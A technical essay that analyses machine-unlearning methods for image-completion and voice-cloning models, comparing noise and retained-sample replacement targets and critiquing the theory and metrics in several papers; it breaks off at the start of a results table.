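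However, a generator needs a source of randomness to match a distribution. When Isola and colleagues supplied random numbers to their generator, it learned to ignore them, and its outputs for a given input hardly varied. A similar generator might fill the garden's border with the same static every time, or with the same picture resembling the retained samples.

Without access to the border, the discriminator can only check whether an image looks like one of its targets. In experiments by Isola and colleagues, a generator trained against such a discriminator produced almost the same picture regardless of the input. The result could be worse with retained-sample targets, because they are all realistic photographs. An accurate restoration of the garden might pass as well as any other picture, so the adversarial loss would do little to make the model forget it. With noise targets, the discriminator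 would learn to accept both photographs and static, but nothing in this loss would link the static to the forget set.

A discriminator frozen after the original training would probably reject static, since it had learned to accept photographs. Li and colleagues keep updating theirs during unlearning. In their formulas, the VQ-GAN loss is adversarial, but the MAGE code they built on uses cross-entropy on tokens, so it is unclear which of the two optima applies to their results.

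### Fresh targets and fixed targets

The averages above arise only if the developer draws a new replacement each time an input comes up. If the developer instead draws and stores one replacement per input, the garden's border always has the same target, and a model can bring the loss to zero by memorising the pair. It would then produce one particular pattern of static or one particular retained photograph, even with squared error. A classifier with a fixed wrong label would become certain of that label instead of spreading its probability evenly.

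Networks are good at this kind of memorising. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image classifiers reached zero training error on randomly assigned labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The classifiers trained on random labels did no better than chance on new images. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a central puzzle for learning theory, because classical reasoning suggests that a model able to fit meaningless labels should also generalise badly when trained on real ones.

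Memorising noise images is much harder than memorising labels. A random label from ten classes contains about 3.3 bits of information, whereas a gap of 128 × 128 colour pixels contains 49,152 separate random numbers. The 10,000 forget-set images that Li and colleagues used with their masked autoencoder would require about 490 million of these numbers, several times the number of parameters in the model. The model could not store them all accurately, and its best output for those it failed to store would again be close to grey. A single fixed pattern for the photographer's picture would be much easier to learn.

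Graves and colleagues assign wrong labels once and then keep them fixed. If a record has a few relabelled copies, the best prediction divides the probability among the labels on those copies. Li and Ghosh use every wrong label, which gives the same optimum as drawing a new wrong label each time.

Fixed and fresh targets differ only when an input comes up more than once. Li and colleagues' pseudocode for their own method draws new noise for every batch, so over five passes each forget-set image would have five noise targets. The average of those five still has a standard deviation of 0.45 per pixel, nearly half that of full static. A model that fitted each image separately would therefore produce faint static, while one that learned a single response for the whole forget set would average over some 50,000 draws and come very close to grey.

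### What the optima predict

The table gives the predicted completion of a forget-set image when the developer draws fresh targets and training reaches the optimum.

| Loss | Noise target | Retained-sample target |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Flat grey | Blurred blend |
| Cross-entropy on tokens | Pieces of static | Sharp pieces of retained images, which may not match |
| Diffusion, replacing x | Static | A sharp picture like the retained ones |
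| Adversarial, discriminator sees the border | Static | A sharp picture like the retained ones |
| Adversarial, discriminator doesn't see the border | Static or a photograph | Any realistic picture, possibly the original |

The choice between noise and retained samples as the target should make little difference for a masked autoencoder, because the average of many varied photographs is itself nearly grey. With a diffusion model, the two targets should produce visibly different results. A single ranking of the targets is therefore unlikely to hold for every kind of model.

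Unlearning runs may be too short to reach these optima. Li, Chang and colleagues trained MAGE for 1,600 passes over ImageNet in batches of 4,096, or about 500,000 updates. Li and colleagues ran unlearning for five passes over 10,000 forget-set images in batches of 64, or about 800 to 1,600 updates, depending on whether retained images shared those batches. The model also starts from parameters that restore the forget set well, so a run that ends early leaves its output somewhere between the original and the new optimum.

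The type of target may affect how far the model gets in training. Lehtinen and colleagues found that independent noise in each pixel of the targets did not slow training, because the random errors largely cancelled out across the image. When they blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels varied together, training took longer but reached similar final quality. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also vary together, so a masked autoencoder may approach the blend of retained images more slowly than it approaches grey.

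The loss also affects what an unfinished run produces. If each pixel moved steadily towards its optimum under squared error, a masked autoencoder halfway to grey would show the garden at half contrast, and someone could restore it with a photo editor. With cross-entropy, a model halfway to its new probabilities would still give the original tokens half their former advantage, so some samples could show recognisable parts of the garden. Real networks won't change this evenly, because their outputs share parameters.

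## Gaussian noise as the replacement target

A developer who chooses noise as the target must also decide where in the model to put it. Li and colleagues tried three places and justify their preferred one with a theoretical argument that fails at several points.

Like the masked autoencoder, the other two image-to-image models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the decoder a list of numbers called the embedding. Below, enc and dec are the encoder and decoder during unlearning, enc₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder, and n is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Double bars mean the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

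### Three places for the noise

In the Noisy Label baseline, the noise is the target picture. For a masked autoencoder, the forget term is

‖dec(enc(T(z))) − n‖

Training updates both the encoder and the decoder. The retain term is the model's ordinary loss on retained images. For VQ-GAN, noise replaces the real image in the adversarial loss.

The Random Encoder baseline uses noise as the target for the embedding instead:

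‖enc(T(z)) − n‖

Here n has the shape of an embedding, and only the encoder changes. This baseline's weakness is that the decoder has learned to generate images only from the encoder's embeddings. Raw noise is unlikely to resemble one, so its effect on the image is hard to predict.

With fresh noise at every step, the expected loss is lowest when the embedding is all zeros. Li and colleagues' theory rules this out by assuming that every embedding has length 1. Gaussian noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so all embeddings of that length are equally far from it on average, and the forget term has no average effect on the encoder. Real encoders evidently depart from this assumption, because the baseline did produce forgetting in the masked autoencoder and VQ-GAN. In the diffusion model, it raised the forget-set FID only from 14.6 to 30.6.

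The method that Li and colleagues propose passes the noise through the original encoder first:

‖enc(T(z)) − enc₀(T(n))‖

The developer generates an image of Gaussian noise, cuts out its centre as they would with a photograph, and gives the remaining border to the original encoder. The resulting embedding becomes the target, so the encoder learns to give the border of the garden photograph an embedding that it used to give to noise. This target is always an embedding the original encoder can produce, whereas raw noise used as the target may not be.

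Random Encoder and the proposed method have the same retain term and train the same parameters, so comparing them isolates the effect of embedding the noise. Noisy Label uses a different retain term and also trains the decoder, so the position of the noise is only one possible reason for any difference between its scores and those of the proposed method.

### Training only the encoder

The full loss of the proposed method is

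L = ‖enc(T(x)) − enc₀(T(x))‖ + α · ‖enc(T(z)) − enc₀(T(n))‖

At each step, the developer crops one batch each of retained, forget-set and new noise images, computes their embeddings and adjusts the encoder to reduce L. The decoder's parameters stay fixed.

The retain term compares embeddings with those of the original encoder, not with the true images. For the masked autoencoder and VQ-GAN, neither the retain term nor the forget term uses the part of the image that the crop removed, so a company could apply the method with only the border of a photographer's picture.

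Li and colleagues describe the method as more efficient than adjusting the whole model. Training doesn't run the decoder, but it requires a second copy of the encoder in memory. In a masked autoencoder the decoder is the smaller part, so leaving it unchanged saves relatively few parameter updates.

If the encoder matched its target exactly, the model would fill the centre of the garden image with whatever the original model draws inside a border of noise, which need not be more noise. The noise pixels are independent of each other, so the border contains no information about the centre, and a masked autoencoder that minimised its squared error would fill the gap with grey. Li and colleagues describe the forget-set completions of their diffusion model and VQ-GAN as random noise.

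Because the noise changes at every step, the encoder can't match each target. The best it can do is output the geometric median of the embeddings that the original encoder gives to noise. This median may be close to every target if the original encoder gives all noise samples nearly the same embedding, which seems likely, but Li and colleagues do not report measuring this.

In their work on controllable unlearning, Feng and colleagues compare completed images instead of embeddings. Their forget term is the distance between the new model's completion of a forget-set image and the original model's completion of a noise image. They adjust both the encoder and the decoder.

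### The diffusion version

A diffusion model's encoder receives the cropped picture T(z), the mixture of image and noise, and the proportion η. For this model, Li and colleagues use the target

enc₀(T(z), n, η)

so noise replaces the mixture but the cropped photograph stays. The target for the garden picture therefore still depends on the garden's border.

To predict the particular noise γ in the mixture, the decoder needs information about γ, and the target contains none. In many diffusion models, the decoder receives outputs from several stages of the encoder. Li and colleagues combine all these outputs into one list before comparing them, so the forget term covers every stage. At the optimum, the decoder would receive the same embedding regardless of the noise in the mixture, so it couldn't predict which noise to remove. This would explain why static remains in the completed pictures.

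The formula for the Noisy Label baseline on diffusion models is ambiguous. As printed, the forget term is

‖dec(enc(T(z), η, η)) − γ‖

Elsewhere in the paper, η is the number that sets the proportions of image and noise. Here the first η is Gaussian noise, while the second is presumably still that number. The diffusion formula for Random Encoder also uses η for both.

The surrounding text supports two readings. Li and colleagues write, when they introduce the baseline, that noise replaces the true images. The mixture would then be √η·n + √(1−η)·γ, and a model trained to its optimum would generate real static, as calculated earlier. Below the formula, however, they write that noise replaces the mixture itself, in which case the best prediction is 0, as noted earlier.

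A model that always predicts 0 would treat the whole mixture as image. At each step, a deterministic sampler would multiply the mixture by √(η′/η), where η′ is the next, higher proportion. Going from η = 0.01 to η = 1 would make the starting noise ten times stronger. Software that limits pixels to the normal range would then set most of them to the maximum or minimum. The output would be static under both readings, but much harsher under this one.

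The code could settle which version produced the results. Li and colleagues link to a repository, but it was still private during a compliance review, according to an undated comment that one of them apparently posted on the paper's Hugging Face page.

### Why the theory chooses a Gaussian

The theory starts from Li and colleagues' definition of unlearning, which asks for the same distribution of outputs as before on the retain set and a very different one on the forget set. They measure the difference by the KL divergence:

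KL(P‖Q) = average over P of log(P/Q)

Here P is the distribution of the forget-set images, which the paper assumes the original model reproduces almost perfectly, and Q is the distribution of the new model's outputs.

In an appendix, Li and colleagues prove that the divergence from P to Q is infinite for infinitely many choices of Q. To construct one, they take any region where P has some probability, set Q to zero there and rescale the rest. An infinite target would make training unstable, so they restrict Q to distributions with the same mean and covariance as P. According to their Lemma 1, the divergence under this restriction is largest when Q is Gaussian. Feng and colleagues repeat the lemma under the name "Divergence Upper Bound". Both papers cite Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory*.

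The lemma is false as printed, as a one-pixel example shows. Let P be uniform between −√3 and √3, and let Q be uniform over two bands, from −1.427 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.427. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so Q satisfies the restriction. About 46% of P's values fall outside the two bands, where Q has zero probability, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite. The divergence from P to the standard Gaussian is only about 0.18 nats.

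Li and colleagues use the same construction in their appendix. The width of the bands is chosen only to keep the variance at 1. The counterexample also works with a finite divergence. If Q draws from the bands 99% of the time and from the standard Gaussian otherwise, its mean and variance stay the same and the divergence is 1.89 nats, still more than ten times the Gaussian's.

| Distribution (all with mean 0 and variance 1) | Entropy, in nats | KL divergence from P, in nats |
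|---|---|---|
| P itself | 1.24 | 0 |
| Standard Gaussian | 1.42 | 0.18 |
| Bands 99% of the time, Gaussian 1% | 0.65 | 1.89 |
| Two bands | 0.62 | Infinite |

The textbook does establish the fact in the entropy column, which is that the Gaussian has the highest entropy (unpredictability) of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. The proof uses KL(Q‖Gaussian), which equals the Gaussian's entropy minus that of Q and can't be negative. This limits the entropy of Q but not KL(P‖Q), which depends on the probability that Q gives to values drawn from P.

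Among all Gaussians, however, the one with the same mean and covariance as P has the smallest divergence from P. In the example, a Gaussian with variance 4 is 0.49 nats from P, and one with variance 1 centred on 3 is 4.68 nats away. The restriction in Lemma 1 therefore selects the Gaussian closest to the forget-set pictures.

### From divergence to distance

Li and colleagues can't compute the KL divergence between distributions of whole images, so they replace it in two steps. They first switch to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They then prove that reducing the distance between embeddings raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

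The first step treats maximizing mutual information with the noise n as equivalent to matching its distribution, but these are different goals. If the model's output were n + 5, anyone could recover n exactly from it, so the mutual information would be as high as possible, but the output would have the wrong distribution. A model that generated its own independent Gaussian noise would have exactly the right distribution and no mutual information with n.

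On the forget set, the mutual information is also zero for any encoder. The model receives the cropped garden picture, while the algorithm draws n separately at each step, so the output contains no information about n. Training can still raise the lower bound in the theorem, but never above zero. If the developer instead drew one noise image per photograph and reused it at every step, a model could memorise the pairs, and the mutual information could be positive.

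The proof for the forget set also assumes that the original model can perfectly complete a noise image from its border, which no model can do when the pixels are independent.

On the retain set, the two variables are at least related, because the model receives part of the picture it should reproduce. The guarantee is still weak. If the training batch is large and its embeddings are orthogonal, the lower bound stays just under 1 nat (about 1.4 bits) even when the new encoder matches the original exactly, which is far less than the information in a photograph.

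Even when training succeeds, minimizing the distance loss may not achieve the original KL objective, which requires outputs distributed like Gaussian noise. If a masked autoencoder's encoder mapped every forget-set picture to one compromise embedding, the model would generate the same patch for all of them, and the KL divergence would be infinite. The theory doesn't explain why embedded noise should be the best target, so the method has to be justified by its experimental results.

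### Independent pixels

Lemma 1 requires noise with the same covariance as the forget-set images. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so its covariance matrix has nearly 39 billion entries. Li and colleagues estimate that storing it would take 144 gigabytes of memory, so they use the identity matrix instead. Each pixel value then has variance 1 and is independent of the others, so the noise looks like ordinary static.

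They base this choice on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose small images make the full matrix easy to compute. Most off-diagonal entries were close to zero. But this could happen even if every pixel closely matched its neighbours, as pixels in photographs usually do, because most pairs of pixels are far apart. In a greyscale CIFAR image with 1,024 pixels, each pixel has at most eight immediate neighbours, less than 1% of the others.

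A developer can draw noise with the forget set's exact covariance without building the covariance matrix, so memory isn't a real obstacle. They subtract the average picture from each forget-set picture, multiply each result by its own random Gaussian number, add the results, and divide by the square root of the number of pictures. For 10,000 pictures this takes about two billion multiplications, a small job for a graphics processor.

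With a small forget set, however, using the exact covariance would risk reproducing the images to be forgotten. If the set contained only the photographer's picture and the developer subtracted the average of the whole training set, each noise sample would show her garden at a random contrast, as a negative half the time. Using the identity matrix as the covariance avoids this because it does not depend on the forget set.

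The Gaussian with the forget set's exact covariance is the closest one to the forget-set images, so using it instead of independent noise would lower the divergence that Li and colleagues' theory tries to maximise. They nevertheless expect the exact covariance to reduce image quality on the forget set further. For two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.9, switching from the exact covariance to independent noise adds 0.83 nats to the divergence.

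### Whether noise hides membership

Li and colleagues argue that matching the mean and covariance helps protect privacy because it preserves the statistical patterns of the training set, making it "statistically challenging" for an observer to tell whether an output comes from the forget set.

This argument fails because the pixels in Gaussian noise are independent. The correlation between neighbouring pixels is commonly above 0.9 in photographs but 0 in Gaussian noise. A gap of 128 × 128 pixels contains about 16,000 horizontal pairs of neighbours, enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.01. A simple program could therefore separate the two kinds of output almost without error, and a person could do it at a glance.

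Noise with the exact covariance would be harder to detect by this test, but it would still look like soft clouds of colour without edges or objects. Also, a large KL divergence means two distributions are easy to tell apart, so a method that maximises it can't rely on them being hard to distinguish.

The static can reveal who asked to be forgotten. If the model returns static when given the border of the garden picture but completes other photographs normally, this suggests that the garden picture or similar ones were in the forget set. Varshney and Torra expect a retrained model to apply the general patterns it learned from other pictures, so it would give no such signal.

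A narrower privacy claim is more plausible. Someone who sees only the noise probably can't tell which photograph the model received. Li and colleagues support this with a test that uses the original model to try to rebuild the surroundings from the noise. This hides the content of the picture, but not the fact that somebody requested its removal.

### Gaussian against uniform noise

Li and colleagues also tested whether the noise distribution matters. They repeated their method on the masked autoencoder and VQ-GAN with noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then compared 500 completions from each set at several crop sizes. Gaussian noise generally produced more forgetting than uniform noise, with higher FID, lower inception scores and lower CLIP similarity on the forget set. They take this as support for Lemma 1.

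The experiment changed the strength of the noise as well as its shape. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, against 1 for the Gaussian, so its standard deviation is 58% as large. A fair test of shape would have used uniform noise between −√3 and √3, which also has a variance of 1.

In the masked autoencoder, the strength of the noise is the more likely explanation. The first layer divides the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and computes weighted sums of the 768 colour values in each patch. Sums of so many independent values are usually close to Gaussian, whether the values themselves are Gaussian or uniform, so after this layer the two kinds of noise would differ mainly in strength. If stronger noise causes more forgetting, Gaussian noise with a larger variance might work even better.

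### The practical case for noise

One advantage of noise that doesn't depend on the theory is that it gives the loss a minimum, which gradient ascent does not. Any other replacement target does the same, so this is a reason to relabel but not to choose noise in particular.

The stronger reason for using noise is that it contains no picture. A model that learns to produce it can't expose another person's photograph in place of the photographer's, and the developer doesn't need to check the targets for private material. Noise also takes almost no compute to generate in any quantity. A plain grey picture would have the same advantages, and for a masked autoencoder trained on target pictures, it would lead to the same optimum as noise without the random variation in the loss. The ablation by Li and colleagues compares only two kinds of noise, so it doesn't show whether randomness helps.

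Feng and colleagues considered a more natural-looking target than noise. A developer could mask the private part of a picture, have a model fill the gap from the background, and train the unlearned model to reproduce the result. They object that the filled-in picture might still contain the private information, though they think an extra discriminator or reinforcement learning could prevent this. They also call the approach a "superficial form of unlearning" that merely confuses what the model knows, and write that in their experience noise may have a more pronounced effect. They don't report an experiment comparing the two. A more pronounced effect on the output would not show that noise removes more from the parameters, because noise differs more from the original picture than a plausible replacement does.

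## Retained samples as the replacement target

If the replacement target comes from the retain set, the model can return something plausible, such as another person's garden, instead of noise. The developer then has to decide which retained output should replace each forgotten one.

Li and colleagues credit this type of target to research on data redaction, which changes a trained model so that it stops producing unwanted outputs. These outputs don't have to come from the training data, so redaction is a form of suppression.

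### Redaction in an image generator

In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) aim to make the generator of a generative adversarial network follow the distribution of the training data with a set of unwanted outputs, Ω, removed.

They show how redaction differs from removal using an example of 80 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, where the unwanted numbers are those at least 1.5 away from 0. If a developer deletes these and fits a new Gaussian to the rest, the new Gaussian is narrower but still extends into the unwanted region. With plenty of data, the unwanted share would fall from 13.4% to about 4.3%, whereas redaction requires it to be zero.

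The generators in these experiments receive only random numbers, so the developer has no condition to pair with a new target. Kong and Chaudhuri instead change the examples that train the discriminator. Retained images count as real, and the fake images come from a mixture:

p_fake = λ·p_G + (1 − λ)·p_Ω

Here p_G is the distribution of the generator's own images, p_Ω is the distribution of unwanted images, and λ sets the proportions. The discriminator learns to reject unwanted images, even real photographs, so it no longer accepts similar images from the generator. Kong and Chaudhuri prove that the best generator under this loss produces exactly the retained distribution.

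On CIFAR-10, a classifier recognised 13% of the original generator's images as aeroplanes. This fell to 0.75% after 30 epochs of redaction, while the original training took 200 epochs. On MNIST, the share of zeros fell from 11% to 0.008% in eight epochs.

Kong and Chaudhuri also tried deleting images similar to the unwanted class and retraining from scratch. When frogs were the unwanted class, the classifier still labelled 5.8% of the retrained generator's images as frogs, compared with 0.8% after redaction. Some of those images may show odd shapes rather than frogs, since the classifier had to give every image one of ten labels.

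During redaction, random numbers that had produced an aeroplane gradually came to produce an object from another class, but the new picture still looked broadly like the old one. Nobody chose these replacements, and the generator apparently changed each output only about as much as the discriminator required.

### Redirecting a condition

Most current generators take a condition, such as a prompt, which lets the developer choose the replacement. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, pair each redacted condition c with a permitted one, ĉ, which they call the reference conditional. The new model should satisfy

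p_new(· | c) = p_old(· | ĉ) if c is redacted
p_new(· | c) = p_old(· | c) otherwise

where p(· | c) is the distribution of outputs for condition c. If the developer redacts "blue" and chooses "red" as its replacement, a prompt for a blue bird should produce what the original model would have drawn for a red one.

Many generators have a conditioning network, which turns the condition into numbers for the rest of the model. Kong and Chaudhuri change only this network. In a simple model with a few class labels, each label can have its own column of weights. The developer copies the permitted label's column over the redacted label's column, which satisfies the definition exactly without any training. They did this for a generator of handwritten digits, so that requests for 0, 1, 2 and 3 produced 9, 8, 7 and 6. Outputs for the other digits did not change.

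Text prompts have too many possible values for this, so the developer trains a new conditioning network H′ to imitate the old one. This is called distillation. The loss is

L = E‖H′(c) − H(c)‖ + α·E‖H′(c) − H(ĉ)‖

The first average covers permitted conditions and the second covers redacted ones. The target for a redacted prompt is the original network's representation of the permitted prompt, so the developer needs captions but no images.

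Kong and Chaudhuri tested this on a text-to-image model of birds. After they redirected "blue" to "red", 89.7% of the model's pictures for "blue" captions matched the "red" version of the caption better than the original, up from 3.2% before redaction. The inception score for other captions barely changed, from 5.18 to 5.21, and training took about half an hour on one graphics processor. Redirecting both "yellow" and "red" to "black" was harder because it affected a third of all captions, but the share of matching pictures still rose from 6.0% to 84.2%.

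They then searched for prompts that would bring the redacted content back, changing one word at a time. The search succeeded for 35.5% of the "blue" captions and 65.7% of those about blue or red wings. A network that has learned to treat one phrase as another can apparently still produce the redacted content when the prompt is worded differently.

The same method also worked on voices. DiffWave, a diffusion model that turns spectrograms into sound, was trained on recordings of one woman reading. Kong and Chaudhuri redacted five voices that were not in its training data. For each one, they used a voice converter to produce clips with the same words and timing in the original reader's voice. After redaction with a version of the method that used a larger conditioning network, a classifier still recognised the unwanted voice in 3% to 16% of clips for the four women. For the one man, the figure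 was 40% with the settings they judged best overall.

### The Retain Label baseline

Li and colleagues adapted the idea to image completion as their Retain Label baseline. The retain term is the model's ordinary training loss. For the diffusion model, the forget term is

‖dec(enc(T(z), x̃, η)) − γ‖, with x̃ = √η·x + √(1−η)·γ

As before, z is a forget-set image, x is a retained image and γ is the noise the model has to predict. The model receives the border of the garden (z) and a noisy version of a retained image (x), such as a kitchen. It learns to predict the noise in the kitchen image, so during generation it should denoise towards a retained image inside the garden's border.

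The retain term gives the model the same noisy kitchen with the kitchen's own border, and the correct answer is again γ. Since the answer is the same with either border, this training might teach the model to rely less on borders in general, which would also make its completions of retained pictures fit their borders less well.

For VQ-GAN, the forget term is

C(dec(enc(T(z))), x)

where C is the discriminator's cross-entropy. The retained image x takes the place of the original garden picture as the real example.

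The printed formula for the masked autoencoder has an error. It is identical to the Noisy Label formula, with Gaussian noise n as the target, but the sentence below it describes the target as a retained sample. The intended forget term is presumably

‖dec(enc(T(z))) − x‖

The two baselines have clearly different scores on the masked autoencoder, which suggests that the experiment used retained images and that only the formula is wrong.

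Retain Label is less similar to redaction than the credit suggests. Kong and Chaudhuri choose a permitted condition and train the conditioning network to treat the redacted condition the same way. Retain Label has no replacement condition and instead trains the encoder and decoder on retained images with no particular connection to the forgotten ones.

Li and colleagues' own method is closer to redaction. Its forget term has the same form as the second term of the distillation loss above, with a noise image as the permitted condition.

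### Which retained sample to use

Li and colleagues don't explain how they pair forget-set images with retained ones. Their formulas use the same retained image in both terms, so they may pair each forget-set image with a retained image from the current batch. If so, the pairs would change whenever the batches change between passes over the data.

When each sample to be forgotten is paired with a random retained sample, the result depends on the loss, as calculated earlier. A masked autoencoder produces a blurred blend, while a diffusion model produces sharp pictures that vary.

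Pairing each forgotten sample with a fixed retained sample makes the target easier to learn, and even squared error then gives a sharp result. However, the substitution is also easier to notice. Anyone who asks for several blue birds and gets red ones can work out the rule. If the model always completes the border of the garden photograph with the same kitchen, the kitchen is a sign that somebody asked the company to forget the garden. The kitchen's owner may also object to the model showing their photograph in response to somebody else's.

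A retained image similar to the one being forgotten, such as another garden, fits the border best. It may also require the smallest change to the model, but more of the original could remain. In the experiments with unconditional generators, images kept their general appearance even after changing class, and choosing similar images as targets would make this more likely.

Some resemblance is acceptable if the goal is only to remove the photographs' influence, since a model retrained without them would probably draw a garden too. But if the photographer wants the model never to produce anything recognisable as hers, the developer needs to limit how similar the replacement can be.

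### Replacing a voice

Pairing is harder for speech because the replacement must contain the right words at the right times. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in VoiceBox, a text-to-speech model that can clone a voice from a three-second recording. Such models are called zero-shot because the voice need not be in their training data.

VoiceBox is trained to fill in a masked stretch of a speech spectrogram with 100 frames per second, much as an image-completion model fills in a missing part of an image. It receives the surrounding audio, which shows how the speaker sounds, and a transcript that assigns a speech sound to every frame. In a process similar to diffusion, the network starts from noise and repeatedly predicts the direction from the current mixture of noise and speech towards finished speech.

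If an audiobook narrator asks a company to stop its model from cloning her voice, retraining the model without her recordings would hardly help, because it could still copy her from a new three-second clip. Kim and colleagues measured this with speaker similarity, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two recordings in a network trained to recognise speakers. Ten speakers in the forget set scored 0.708 with the original model and 0.687 with a model retrained without them. Pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 for the same speaker and 0.09 for different speakers.

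To relabel a recording of the speaker being forgotten, the developer needs a recording of someone else saying the same sentence, with every sound in the same frame as in the original. The retained recordings contain other sentences, and even another reading of the same sentence would have different timing.

**Sample-guided unlearning** works around this by joining a retained speaker's recording to the narrator's. The developer joins the two transcripts in the same order and masks all of the retained recording. The model receives the narrator's recording and learns to produce the retained speaker's sentence in that speaker's voice. The words and timing match because the target comes with its own transcript.

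This format gives VoiceBox less to learn from, because it has audio on only one side of the gap instead of the usual two. Kim and colleagues decided against placing the mask across the join, because the two speakers differ in tempo and rhythm and the model might learn to speak unnaturally. The format might also teach the model that voices can change partway through a recording, which would make it worse at copying other speakers.

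**Teacher-guided unlearning** uses the original model to generate the missing recording. When VoiceBox receives a transcript but no audio, it generates speech in a voice that depends on its initial random noise. The developer runs a frozen copy of the original model on the narrator's transcript and uses the output, x̄, as the target. Because the transcript also fixes the timing, x̄ contains the same sounds in the same frames as her recording.

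In the redaction method's notation, the permitted condition ĉ is the same text with no voice attached. The target is therefore a sample from the original model rather than a retained speaker's recording.

The forget term is

L_forget = E‖u(x̄) − v(w, y, f)‖²

Here w is a mixture of noise and x̄, y is the transcript, and f is the part of the narrator's recording that the model receives. The network's prediction is v, and u(x̄) is the correct direction towards x̄. The error is computed on the masked frames. As in a diffusion model, the mixture contains traces of the target, so training with squared error need not average the random voices into one.

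The full loss is

L = λ·L_retain + (1 − λ)·L_forget, with λ = 0.2

where L_retain is the ordinary training loss on other speakers. The forget term therefore has four times the weight of the retain term, equivalent to α = 4. Kim and colleagues drew only about 20% of the training examples from the forget set, however. If each term adds up the errors of its examples, the two contribute equally overall.

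### Results on forgotten and other speakers

Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox on 50,000 hours of English speech and chose ten speakers to forget, with about 20 minutes of audio each. They kept five minutes per speaker for testing. The other test speakers came from a collection that was not in the training data.

The table also includes word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output.

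| Method | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, others | Word errors, forgotten | Word errors, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Retrained model | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Sample-guided | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Both relabelling methods made the forgotten voices hard to recognise while keeping the words clear. For other speakers, similarity fell by about 3% with teacher-guided unlearning and 19% with the sample-guided method. Teacher-guided unlearning's similarity score of 0.169 for forgotten speakers is above the average for two different real people, but about a quarter of such pairs score 0.17 or higher.

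The word error rate is needed because a model can score low on speaker similarity simply by producing unintelligible speech. Another method in the comparison pushed the model's output as far as possible from the original model's. It reduced similarity for forgotten speakers to 0.179, but the recogniser got 47.2% of the words wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that this model had learned to return noise.

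Twenty-five listeners broadly confirmed the measurements. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the output's similarity to the forgotten speakers at 4.44 for the original model, 1.45 after sample-guided unlearning and 1.28 after teacher-guided unlearning. They also noticed a small loss of sound quality for forgotten speakers, about half a point on a scale from −3 to 3.

Making a model forget a speaker could also stop it from copying people who sound similar. Kim and colleagues tested this with recordings from other speakers that had a similarity above 0.40 to at least one forgotten recording. The original model copied these voices with a similarity of 0.637. This fell to 0.622 after teacher-guided unlearning and to 0.411 after sample-guided unlearning.

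Forgetting more speakers seemed to hurt only the sample-guided method, whose similarity for other speakers was 0.586 with one forgotten speaker and 0.523 with ten. The teacher-guided method scored 0.624 with one and 0.631 with ten. However, the ten-speaker runs apparently lasted 145,000 steps and the smaller ones 10,000. In the longer runs, similarity for other speakers fell at first and then recovered, so the extra training may have hidden some of the harm from forgetting more speakers.

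The results also depend on guidance, a setting that strengthens the effect of the transcript and voice recording during generation. Without guidance, the teacher-guided model's similarity for forgotten speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.265, and its similarity for other speakers fell to 0.552.

### Measuring whether the new voice is random

Kim and colleagues also wanted the replacement voice to vary. If a model merely changed the pitch of the narrator's voice, a user could shift it back. This objection applies to substitutes derived from her voice. A user could not learn how she sounds from a fixed voice chosen independently of hers, but could still learn that she had asked the company to forget her.

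They propose a measure called speaker-Zero Retrain Forgetting, or spk-ZRF. For each test sentence, the unlearned model speaks it after hearing the test speaker, and the original model speaks it without hearing anyone. The speaker-recognition network turns each output into a list of numbers, which a softmax function converts into positive values that add up to 1. If P and Q are the two resulting lists and M is their average, then

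JSD = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M)

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two lists are identical. A score closer to 1 is meant to show that the unlearned model's voices are nearly as random as those the original model produces without a recording. For other speakers, the score should stay close to the original model's.

| Method | spk-ZRF, forgotten | spk-ZRF, others |
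|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| Retrained model | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| Sample-guided | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.871 | 0.857 |

Teacher-guided unlearning has the best score in both columns, but the range is narrow. The original model, which copies the forgotten speakers closely, already scores 0.846.

A larger problem is that spk-ZRF does not measure variety, because it compares each output with one random voice and never compares the model's outputs with each other. Since the Jensen–Shannon divergence is convex, a single fixed list equal to the average of the random ones would score at least as well as fresh random draws. The same is true of squared error. If a voice with this average profile exists, a model that always used it could score higher than one that chose voices at random.

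Kim and colleagues also plotted the generated voices for eight forgotten speakers. With both relabelling methods, the voices mixed together in the plot regardless of which speaker's voice the model was given. This is more direct evidence of variety than spk-ZRF, although it relies on judging a plot by eye.

### A training-free alternative

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, compared both methods with TruS, which changes the model's internal activations during generation and leaves its parameters alone. TruS first averages the activations for 30 retained speakers. When someone asks for a forgotten voice, it finds the direction S from this average to the forgotten speaker's activations, scaled to length 1. It then changes the activations X at selected layers and steps to

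X′ = X − 1.2·(X·S)·S

A factor of 1 would remove everything in X that lies along S, so the factor of 1.2 leaves a fifth of that component pointing in the opposite direction.

Lee and colleagues used F5-TTS, a different zero-shot model, and adapted the code that Kim and colleagues had released. They again chose ten speakers from the training data for the model to forget. The training times are for two graphics processors.

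| Method | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, others | Word errors, forgotten | spk-ZRF, forgotten | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
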